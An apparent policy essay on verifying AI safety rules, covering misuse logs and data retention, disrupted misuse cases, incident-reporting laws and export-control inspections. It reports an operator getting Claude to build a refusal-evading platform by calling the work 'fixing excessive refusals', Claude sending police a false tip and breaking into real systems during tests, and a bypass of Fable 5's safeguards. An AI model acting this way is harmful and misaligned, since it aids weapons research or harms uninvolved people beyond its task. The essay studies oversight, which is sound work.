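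Storing the requests puts private information at risk, since a law firm's requests may contain its clients' secrets and a hospital's may contain diagnoses. Many business customers therefore had "zero data retention", under which the provider kept neither their requests nor the answers. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps requests and answers for 30 days on every platform, then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

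According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that it expected the policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't, and on 19 August it announced a system meant to detect misuse while preserving zero retention. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away after customers objected. Thirty days is still the default for the current Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible organisations use the model for their own internal work with zero retention for now, while the company builds a new system. An inspector who planned in June to rely on 30 days of logs would therefore have found by September that some customers had none.

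### Copies that nobody logs

When someone runs a copy of a model from open weights, the developer has no requests to search and no account to close, because the software runs on the user's own machine and doesn't need to contact the developer. A website that distributes the weights may record a download, but not what the person did with the file or whom they gave it to. A licence could require users to report misuse, but people planning misuse would ignore it. If a cloud company runs an open model for its customers, it can keep logs, but a user who wants to avoid them can run the model on a rented or purchased computer instead.

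Police who seize that computer may find the model and a history of conversations, but they would normally have to know about the plot first. The developer of an open model also has nothing to base a misuse report on, so a lack of reported misuse is even weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

Some users combine a model that the developer can monitor with one that it cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a military researcher in China who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences and connected that software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could read the requests to Claude and ban the account, but it could not monitor the other model, and a ban would not stop that model from running.

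### Documented cases of misuse

The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. They presented themselves as civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but these details together worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further.

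Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through computers in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further under new identities. The platform began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written most of the code for this because the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

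The classifier flagged the grant application immediately, but the platform was already operating by then. Outsiders can verify very little of this account. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because exposure could harm working scientists who may have meant no harm. Its reasons are good, but without the names a reader can't check whether the platform existed, let alone how much Claude helped. More access wouldn't settle everything. Anthropic had far more evidence than any reader and still did not assert that the scientists intended harm, because the same research could lead to a vaccine.

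Anthropic published more about its cyber cases, including names of malicious programs and internet addresses that attackers had used. In one case, a group that it links to Russian espionage took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach Ukrainian officials and people in the drone industry. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, and a hotel could compare the published details with its own records. Such a comparison can confirm the break-in but not that Claude wrote the malicious programs, because code from a model may look just like code from a person, and only Anthropic has the requests sent to Claude.

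Logs can also identify the wrong person. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys. The attacker's software switched between the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A log would have attributed each request to a paying customer who knew nothing about it.

Post-release evidence can also count in a developer's favour. Anthropic found a researcher who had spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. All of the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger ones. A court that could read those logs would have some evidence that the safeguards limited the help the researcher got. Anthropic also found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models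 in this period, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities by training on its answers. This could be because the safeguards worked or because skilled attackers avoided detection.

### Slow discovery under easy conditions

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site, and the model filled in its form as if it might have information. Nobody was trying to hide anything, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

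The tip was far from a critical harm, but it is useful evidence about delay because the conditions were about as favourable as a developer could hope for. Anthropic was both the user and the developer, so it had the full record and no customer's privacy to protect. It still took more than eleven weeks to find the problem and tell the people affected. The outsiders could confirm the event only because they had their own record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations involved, so someone who read only that report couldn't have known whom to ask.

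Anthropic also searched its own records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. By the end of July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR to review, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as serious. A developer can therefore search on a very large scale once it knows what to look for, but the January case went unnoticed for seven months and might have remained so if staff hadn't had to gather the files again for an outside review.

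### What years without a disaster prove

Inspectors cannot rely on a model's disaster-free record instead of its logs to tell whether the developer has kept the rule, because disasters are too rare. Suppose a compliant model has a 0.1% chance of enabling a disaster each year, and a noncompliant one has a 2% chance. If each year is independent, the compliant model has a 99% chance of going ten years without enabling a disaster, and the noncompliant one has an 82% chance.

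Ten quiet years are therefore likely in both cases. An inspector who initially gave each kind of model a 50% chance would end the decade only 55% sure that the developer had complied. Ruling out the 2% model with 95% confidence would take nearly 150 quiet years, by the rule of three with years in place of trials. No model will be in use that long. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after twelve weeks, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 ten weeks later.

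Pooling developers' records helps only to a limited extent. If ten developers all broke the rule in this way, there would still be a 13% chance of a decade without a disaster. Even if the industry's record eventually became informative, it wouldn't show which developers had complied.

A disaster would be much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one in ten years is about 1% for the compliant model and 18% for the non-compliant one, so the same undecided inspector would become about 95% sure of a breach. This assumes somebody could show the model had enabled the disaster, which would involve the same difficulties as proving causation in court.

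Inspectors could instead count warnings, which are far more common than disasters. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. If Anthropic found 70 next year, misuse might have doubled, or Anthropic might have become better at finding it. Traffic engineers can learn which near misses tend to precede crashes because they have thousands of crashes to study. Nobody has a comparable set of AI-enabled disasters to show how many warnings amount to an unreasonable risk.

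### Duties to attribute and report

Legislators have tried to make developers produce better evidence. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could reliably attribute a model's actions, and critical harms resulting from them, to that model. The clause is easiest to apply to a model that acts on its own, because its developer can give it an identifying credential and record each step it takes. It is harder to apply when someone uses a model's help to make a nerve agent, because that person carries out the attack and the chemical contains no evidence of where they learned to make it. The developer could keep every conversation for years, but the clause didn't set a period for keeping them. It also might have required very little for models with open weights, since attributing harm to them is often impossible.

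Developers also have to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires this "without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice sets precise deadlines. California's deadlines are in Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and New York's are in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
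|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health or property, 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

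These deadlines start when the developer learns about the incident, which may be long after it happened. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and the EU's begin when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that takes 81 days to notice an incident and reports it the next morning has therefore met every deadline in the table.

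California's definition also leaves out most warning signs. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a critical safety incident normally involves actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A nerve agent plot that the police stopped in time would probably not qualify, and neither would the chikungunya platform. New York's amended law uses much the same definition. According to Kilpatrick, the earlier version, signed in December 2025, also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including failures of safeguards. That would have let the state see near misses, which are the only incidents frequent enough to learn from.

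The public will see less than the state does. From January 2028, New York's new AI office must publish an annual report, but its information about incidents will be anonymised and combined. An outsider could learn from it, for example, that four incidents had occurred, but not whether a fifth had gone unreported.

Employees can reveal that managers ignored a warning or left out an embarrassing result, which an inspector who sees only what the company hands over may never discover. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report that one poses a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers too. But employees can't report misuse that nobody inside the company has noticed.

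### Checking logs without reading them

Privacy and inspection would conflict less if an outsider could learn something from a log without reading it. New systems from OpenAI and Anthropic partly allow this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the requests can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them, and the alerts go straight to the customer's staff.

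Either design should work well for a bank that worries about one dishonest employee or a stolen key. Anthropic's design sends the warning to the customer, which is little help if the customer itself is misusing the model, although the company's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Both designs protect customers from snooping by the developer, but they weren't built to let an inspector check the developer. They may make an inspection harder, because the evidence would be scattered among thousands of customers.

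These systems are also new. OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August, and Anthropic planned to introduce its own in phases from the autumn. In late November OpenAI began testing another option with a small group of customers. It uses confidential computing, which isolates data from a computer's operators even while the computer processes it. TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* describes that product as still in alpha.

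Other tools could give an inspector a larger role. Each hour, a developer could compute a short digital fingerprint of its log and deposit the fingerprint with a regulator. If anyone later changed a single character of the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The technique is decades old and costs almost nothing. However, it shows only that the log hasn't changed since the deposit, so it can't reveal requests that the developer never logged, and it's of no use once the developer has deleted the log.

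An inspector could test the log for omissions by sending the model 300 dangerous requests from ordinary accounts, then asking to see how the log recorded them. If all 300 were there, the inspector could estimate, using the rule of three, that no more than about 1% of such requests were missing from the log. The inspector would also learn how many of the 300 the classifiers had flagged, without seeing anyone else's conversations. These results would hold only for requests like the inspector's, and only if the developer hadn't recognised the accounts. As with tests before release, real attackers may write quite different requests.

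Confidential computing could let an inspector answer broader questions. The inspector and the developer would agree on a program that counts, say, how many accounts asked for help with nerve agents and still had access a week later. The hardware would run the program on the log, release only the count, and sign a statement of which program it had run. This relies on the chip maker's security and on the program's ability to recognise a dangerous request. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It would remove the need to trust the chip, but it is much further from practical use at this scale. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, so a developer could perhaps prove a small random sample of its checks but not all of them.

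Nobody appears to have combined these tools into a working inspection of a leading developer's misuse logs, so for now an outsider needs permission to see what the logs contain. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026, in which METR and three other organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems under agreed rules on security, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who can question staff and follow up strange results will probably learn more than they could from any automatic count. But they have this access because the companies agreed to it, whereas SB 1047 would have given an auditor a legal right to the material.

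## How export controls are verified and what carries over to models

Governments have tried for decades to use export controls to keep useful technologies from a few buyers while letting most have them. An exporter of chemical reactors has much the same problem as the developer of a model that can explain chemistry, because one customer will make pesticide and another might make a nerve agent. The United States controls such exports through a system of licences, inspections and penalties that is far older than any AI law. Inspectors have several advantages under this system that they would lack with an AI model, yet smugglers have still got AI chips worth billions of dollars out of the country.

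### What the law controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or weapons-related uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a classification number, as a core part of the system. The list usually describes items by measurable properties. One entry covers chemical reaction vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 litres and have an inner surface of glass or certain other corrosion-resistant materials. The classification and the destination together usually determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

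An unlisted item can need a licence too, because of who wants it or why. BIS publishes lists of restricted parties, such as the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that exporters usually can't supply without a licence. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item, so even an ordinary pump needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a chemical weapons plant. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and according to BIS guidance (2024), officials can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

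BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how much an exporter has to find out. It lists red flags, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers or a customer who declines routine installation. An exporter that notices a red flag has to look into it, and should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS if the red flag remains unexplained. Without a red flag, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. But an exporter can't protect itself by telling its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use.

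If a manufacturer in Ohio shows controlled drawings to a foreign engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though the drawings never cross a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter specifies which items or activities now need a licence, and a recipient that goes ahead without one faces the usual penalties for breaking a licence requirement. BIS can act quickly because it doesn't have to change the public control list first. In 2022 it sent such letters to chip companies before it published new rules on exports to China. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported a lawyer's complaint that the letters cover items missing from the control list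 and lead to unequal treatment. A competitor that hasn't received a letter can go on selling a similar product.

### One shipment from order to inspection

Suppose a pesticide company abroad orders a 5,000-litre glass-lined reactor from a US manufacturer, and exporting it to that country requires a licence. The manufacturer checks the buyer and the freight company against the lists of restricted parties and looks for red flags. It then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, naming the buyer and describing the reactor and its intended use. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It can visit the buyer before it decides, though it made only 54 such visits in the 2025 fiscal year.

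If BIS grants the licence, the manufacturer files an export record with the government and hands the reactor to a shipping line, which issues a bill of lading. BIS may later choose this shipment for an inspection called an end-use check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist in the United States makes the choice and tries to collect the licence, the export record, the shipping papers and a description or photograph of the item. After the visit is arranged with the foreign government or the company, an export control officer goes to the factory and asks to see the reactor.

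The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the reactor as the licence allows, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as a missing reactor. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company. A supervisor makes the final decision. After an "unfavorable" rating, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead.

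The officer has several advantages over someone inspecting an AI model. The reactor is a single object with a serial number, and it should be at a known address, held by a named company. The manufacturer, the shipping line, two customs services and the buyer may all have records of it, so a forger would have to make several sets of papers agree. A buyer that has sold the reactor would need a substitute to show the officer.

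The officer knows much less about how the company uses the reactor. The company might make pesticide on the day of the visit and a nerve agent precursor a month later. Chemical stocks and production records would help, but an end-use check mostly establishes where an item is and who has it, and the officer infers its use from that.

The manufacturer's own compliance is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on what the buyer eventually makes. If the manufacturer ships the reactor without the required licence, it has broken the law even if the buyer makes only pesticide. A manufacturer that had a licence, described the sale honestly, met the licence's conditions and had no reason for suspicion has normally complied, even if the buyer later makes a nerve agent. BIS judges the risk when it grants the licence, so an inspector who later examines the manufacturer doesn't have to judge it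 again. The ban in SB 1047, by contrast, would have made the developer answerable for the risk itself.

### How many shipments anyone inspects

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. It completed over 1,400 the year before, according to the findings in a House bill copied on congress.wiki. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. Axios (2025) reported in June that BIS had twelve of these officers, or about 135 checks each. One of them covered South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. BIS has since asked for 40 more officers in its 2027 budget request, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports.

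The inspector general found that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items each year. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. BIS rated 544 of these 676 checks favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. About one check in seven was therefore inconclusive, even with a physical item and a named recipient.

These figures don't show what share of all exports goes astray. BIS specialists look for risky shipments, and the auditors found that each used a different method. One searched transactions from the past year, and another searched the past five years. If BIS also inspected 300 licensed shipments at random and found every item in place, it could conclude by the rule of three that no more than about 1% of such shipments were missing. BIS could draw that sample from its list of licences, but the list wouldn't include goods smuggled without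 one.

The records were also less complete than the procedure suggests. Of 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the official file. Staff found further documents for 79 of these but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's report of the visit. Staff should have put the parties to unverified checks on the watch list within days, but in 15 of the 94 cases they never did, and in one they took 706 days. BIS agreed with four of the auditors' six recommendations.

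The auditors could at least identify these failures, because they knew what each file should have contained and could ask for it. Records have also supported serious penalties, such as the $95 million that Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay BIS in July 2025 for exporting chip-design software and hardware to companies on the Entity List. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions of people and companies in the 2025 fiscal year. But we can't tell from convictions how many violations went unnoticed, and the auditors concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

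### AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It defined the chips by measurable characteristics such as computing performance, and tightened the limits a year later. On paper, these chips should be one of the easier technologies to control, because their performance and number are easy to check and large groups of them sit in data centres that need a lot of power.

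Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, responded partly by designing the H20, a chip for China that met the limits. The US government required a licence to export it in April 2025 and relaxed the restriction in July. Other companies bought the forbidden chips through intermediaries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

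Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips publicly alleged to have left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put between 10% and 80%. For the same number of detected chips, a 10% rate implies a total eight times as large as an 80% rate.

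CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) also gave a wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which is hard to reconcile with even the low end of Epoch AI's range.

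Physical goods leave traces that help researchers estimate how much is smuggled. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. This gap isn't proof of smuggling, because trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. But a smuggler who deceives customs in one country may still leave a record in the other. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so a buyer there has less reason to hide them.

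Even a count of chips can be disputed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. But Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of those said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

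Exporters have also missed or ignored red flags. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, a case much like the bakery with the lasers. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. Another order on Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia's own staff, and its 2,400 chips are still on the list.

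Chinese companies can also use the chips without smuggling them. Megaspeed rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and others, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. An inspector could verify compliance with the export rule by finding every rented chip in its proper place, but this would not show who was using the chips.

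### Encryption software

Encryption turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read. Banks and spies both need it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption products as munitions. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one.

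Officials could check the key length by examining the product, much as they can measure a reactor. They had far less control over where the software went. Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP, which friends put online in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for almost three years, then dropped the case without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book. The rules on electronic copies didn't cover books, so volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and published a working program.

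The 40-bit limit also became outdated. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. American companies complained that foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated the right to free speech, but it later withdrew that ruling so the case could be reheard.

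In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review, and lifted most controls on code that anyone could download. It kept tighter rules for some customers and products. BIS's *15 C.F.R. Part 748* still described a review of certain encryption items before they could be exported under a licence exemption. BIS can verify that a company submitted its product for review and described it correctly, but it no longer tries to keep ordinary strong encryption from most of the world.

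### The intrusion-software entry

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added an entry on "intrusion software". The members were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entry controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, because that would have restricted every infected computer that crossed a border.

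An inspector could check whether a spyware company had a licence for each government customer. Because these companies had few customers and signed contracts with them, the rule suited them fairly well, but it was a bad fit for security researchers. The code the hospital engineer uses to demonstrate a flaw may also defeat a protection and run instructions from outside. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, researchers and software companies objected that they would need licences to explain a flaw to a colleague or a software maker abroad. They might have had to wait weeks for permission while attackers were already using the flaw.

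BIS received more than 250 comments and didn't put the proposal into force. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted the exchange of technology for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to attacks. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, with a licence exemption for most other cybersecurity exports. The exemption doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

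These changes made the rule far less harmful to defenders, but they also made it depend more on purpose. An official can't tell from the code alone whether a researcher sent it to get a flaw repaired, and also has to look at the recipient, the accompanying messages and what the researcher knew. AI developers have run into the same difficulty with requests to find software flaws.

### What changes when the item is a model

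A developer can export a model's abilities by letting people abroad use a hosted model, releasing open weights, or sharing the model's answers. The June 2026 order against two Claude models raised the question of whether remote use counts as an export. The table compares what an inspector could work with in each case, without settling that question.

| | Shipped AI chip | Hosted model | Open weights | A model's answer |
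|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a chip factory | The user gets no copy, though a thief might steal the weights | Anyone with a copy can make another | Copy and paste |
| Recall | Somebody has to find and seize it | The provider can end access at once | Practically impossible | Practically impossible |
| Identity of the recipient | A named buyer, which may be a front | An account holder, who may share or resell access | Unknown after the first download, and often before | The account holder at first, then anyone |
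| Visibility of the end use | Partly visible on a visit | The provider can see requests and answers but not what people do afterwards | None for the developer | None once it leaves the conversation |

In some ways a hosted model is easier to police than a reactor. The reactor's manufacturer deals with the customer at the sale and perhaps again for repairs, but every use of a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. A classifier can examine every request, whereas BIS visits less than 1% of exported items. BIS also can't switch off the pesticide company's reactor if the company turns out to be a front for a weapons programme. A provider can close an account within minutes, although it can't take back the answers it has already given.

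A different advantage of a reactor's paper trail is that several organisations hold parts of it. Juniewicz could compare Chinese and Malaysian customs records without needing records from smugglers in either country. An inspector who reads a hosted model's request logs usually has no independent record to compare them with.

Open weights are harder to control than chips. If someone smuggles a chip to China, an auditor can find that it is missing by comparing purchases with stock. The same check can't detect a copied model, because the original stays where it was. The export regulations also generally exclude published software and technology, so a developer that posts its weights publicly may need no licence.

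In January 2025, BIS created a classification for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models under the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would withdraw it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS planned the formal withdrawal for the end of the 2026 fiscal year. BIS still lists a red flag in its guidance for cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train such a model. It warns of a substantial risk that the weights will leave the country because they are digital. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and says this is why the agencies have imposed so few.

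A model's answers raise export control problems even if nobody copies or alters its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers these answers because it controls technical information whatever its source. In tests by the Law Reform Institute with an expert on arms exports, models from four leading US developers each produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The testers used ordinary questions, without jailbreaks, and didn't build anything to check the answers.

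One classification covers thousands of identical reactors, but a model writes a new answer each time, and an expert can take hours to decide whether a single answer falls under the controls. The licence requirement may also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. Published information is generally exempt, so combined facts raise the same problem as they do under the exemptions in SB 1047 and SB 53. According to an article in Just Security, the developer of a hosted model is probably the exporter and could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The article recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and accepting that no developer can prevent every failure.

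### The comparison with nuclear inspection

In June 2026, the physicist Steven Koonin argued more broadly in *Regulating AI Development* that AI has nothing like the materials and plants that nuclear inspectors can check. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to obtain uranium or plutonium and build large plants to process it. Satellites and air samples can help detect those plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit them and measure the material. With AI, he argues, the knowledge is public, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a data centre training a model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. He places biological weapons between the two, because companies that make DNA can at least look for dangerous sequences in their orders.

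Nuclear inspectors can also compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount they measure. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and sends away 60 kg, it should have 190 kg left. If inspectors measure 180 kg, 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The measurements have errors, and Koonin notes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded inspection for a time. Still, removing plutonium reduces a plant's stock, while a model that explains a synthesis can give the same explanation to the next person, so there is no similar loss to measure.

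Koonin's argument concerns the development of powerful models worldwide. He treats regulating how people use AI within one country as a separate problem, and considers it broadly feasible. A rule like SB 1047's ban falls between the two. It applies when a known company releases a model, so the authorities don't have to search for a secret laboratory, and most of what Koonin says about detection matters less. But another of his objections applies directly to such a rule. He doubts that formal safety tests before release would work, because the risks are broad, people can use models in many ways and the technology changes fast.

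### Checking where chips are and what they do

AI does leave one physical trace, since the largest models need thousands of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes chip checks that the government or exporters could introduce within about a year. Visiting in person is the most reliable way to check where the chips are, but it takes a lot of staff. A live video tour is cheaper, but someone could stage it or fake the footage with AI.

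Another method measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150t km away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 km away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or anywhere further north in the country.

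A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply but can't make it look nearer, unless someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. The method doesn't work on boxed chips, so it can't track them through a warehouse. Avellar suggests combining the methods, with a visit or a video inspection when a chip's reply is suspicious or missing. Using this approach on Megaspeed's chips could have produced a list of serial numbers for those that hadn't replied, instead of a dispute about 50,000 missing items.

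It is much harder to check what a chip is doing. Avellar proposes comparing the customer's declared use with company records, which might expose a drone distributor that says it trains medical models. But a real medical company could also use its chips for something else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists more intrusive options, such as inspecting training data, monitoring what models write and restricting chips to approved models. Scher notes that some of the 28 methods he lists aren't ready for use. He also cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He considers that amount effectively undetectable.

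Checks on chips could still help enforce parts of a law on AI models. Data centre records could help confirm whether a training run passed SB 1047's computing threshold, but they couldn't show whether the finished model would give someone a missing step in a plan to cause critical harm. If that person used open weights, a single rented server might be enough, and it would look like any other customer's. Chips that ran only approved models could stop them, unless they could get an older, unrestricted chip. Whoever approved the models would first have to judge the same risk that the developer has to judge before release.

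## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier, to every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department was using export law, not a rule like SB 1047's ban. But officials and the company disagreed about how well Fable's safeguards worked and whether the model gave anyone help that they couldn't get elsewhere, and a court applying that ban would have had to consider much the same questions.

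### Eighteen days

The dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the administration about the bypass on 11 June.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two versions of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both may be true, since officials could have talked for hours without explaining what Amazon had found.

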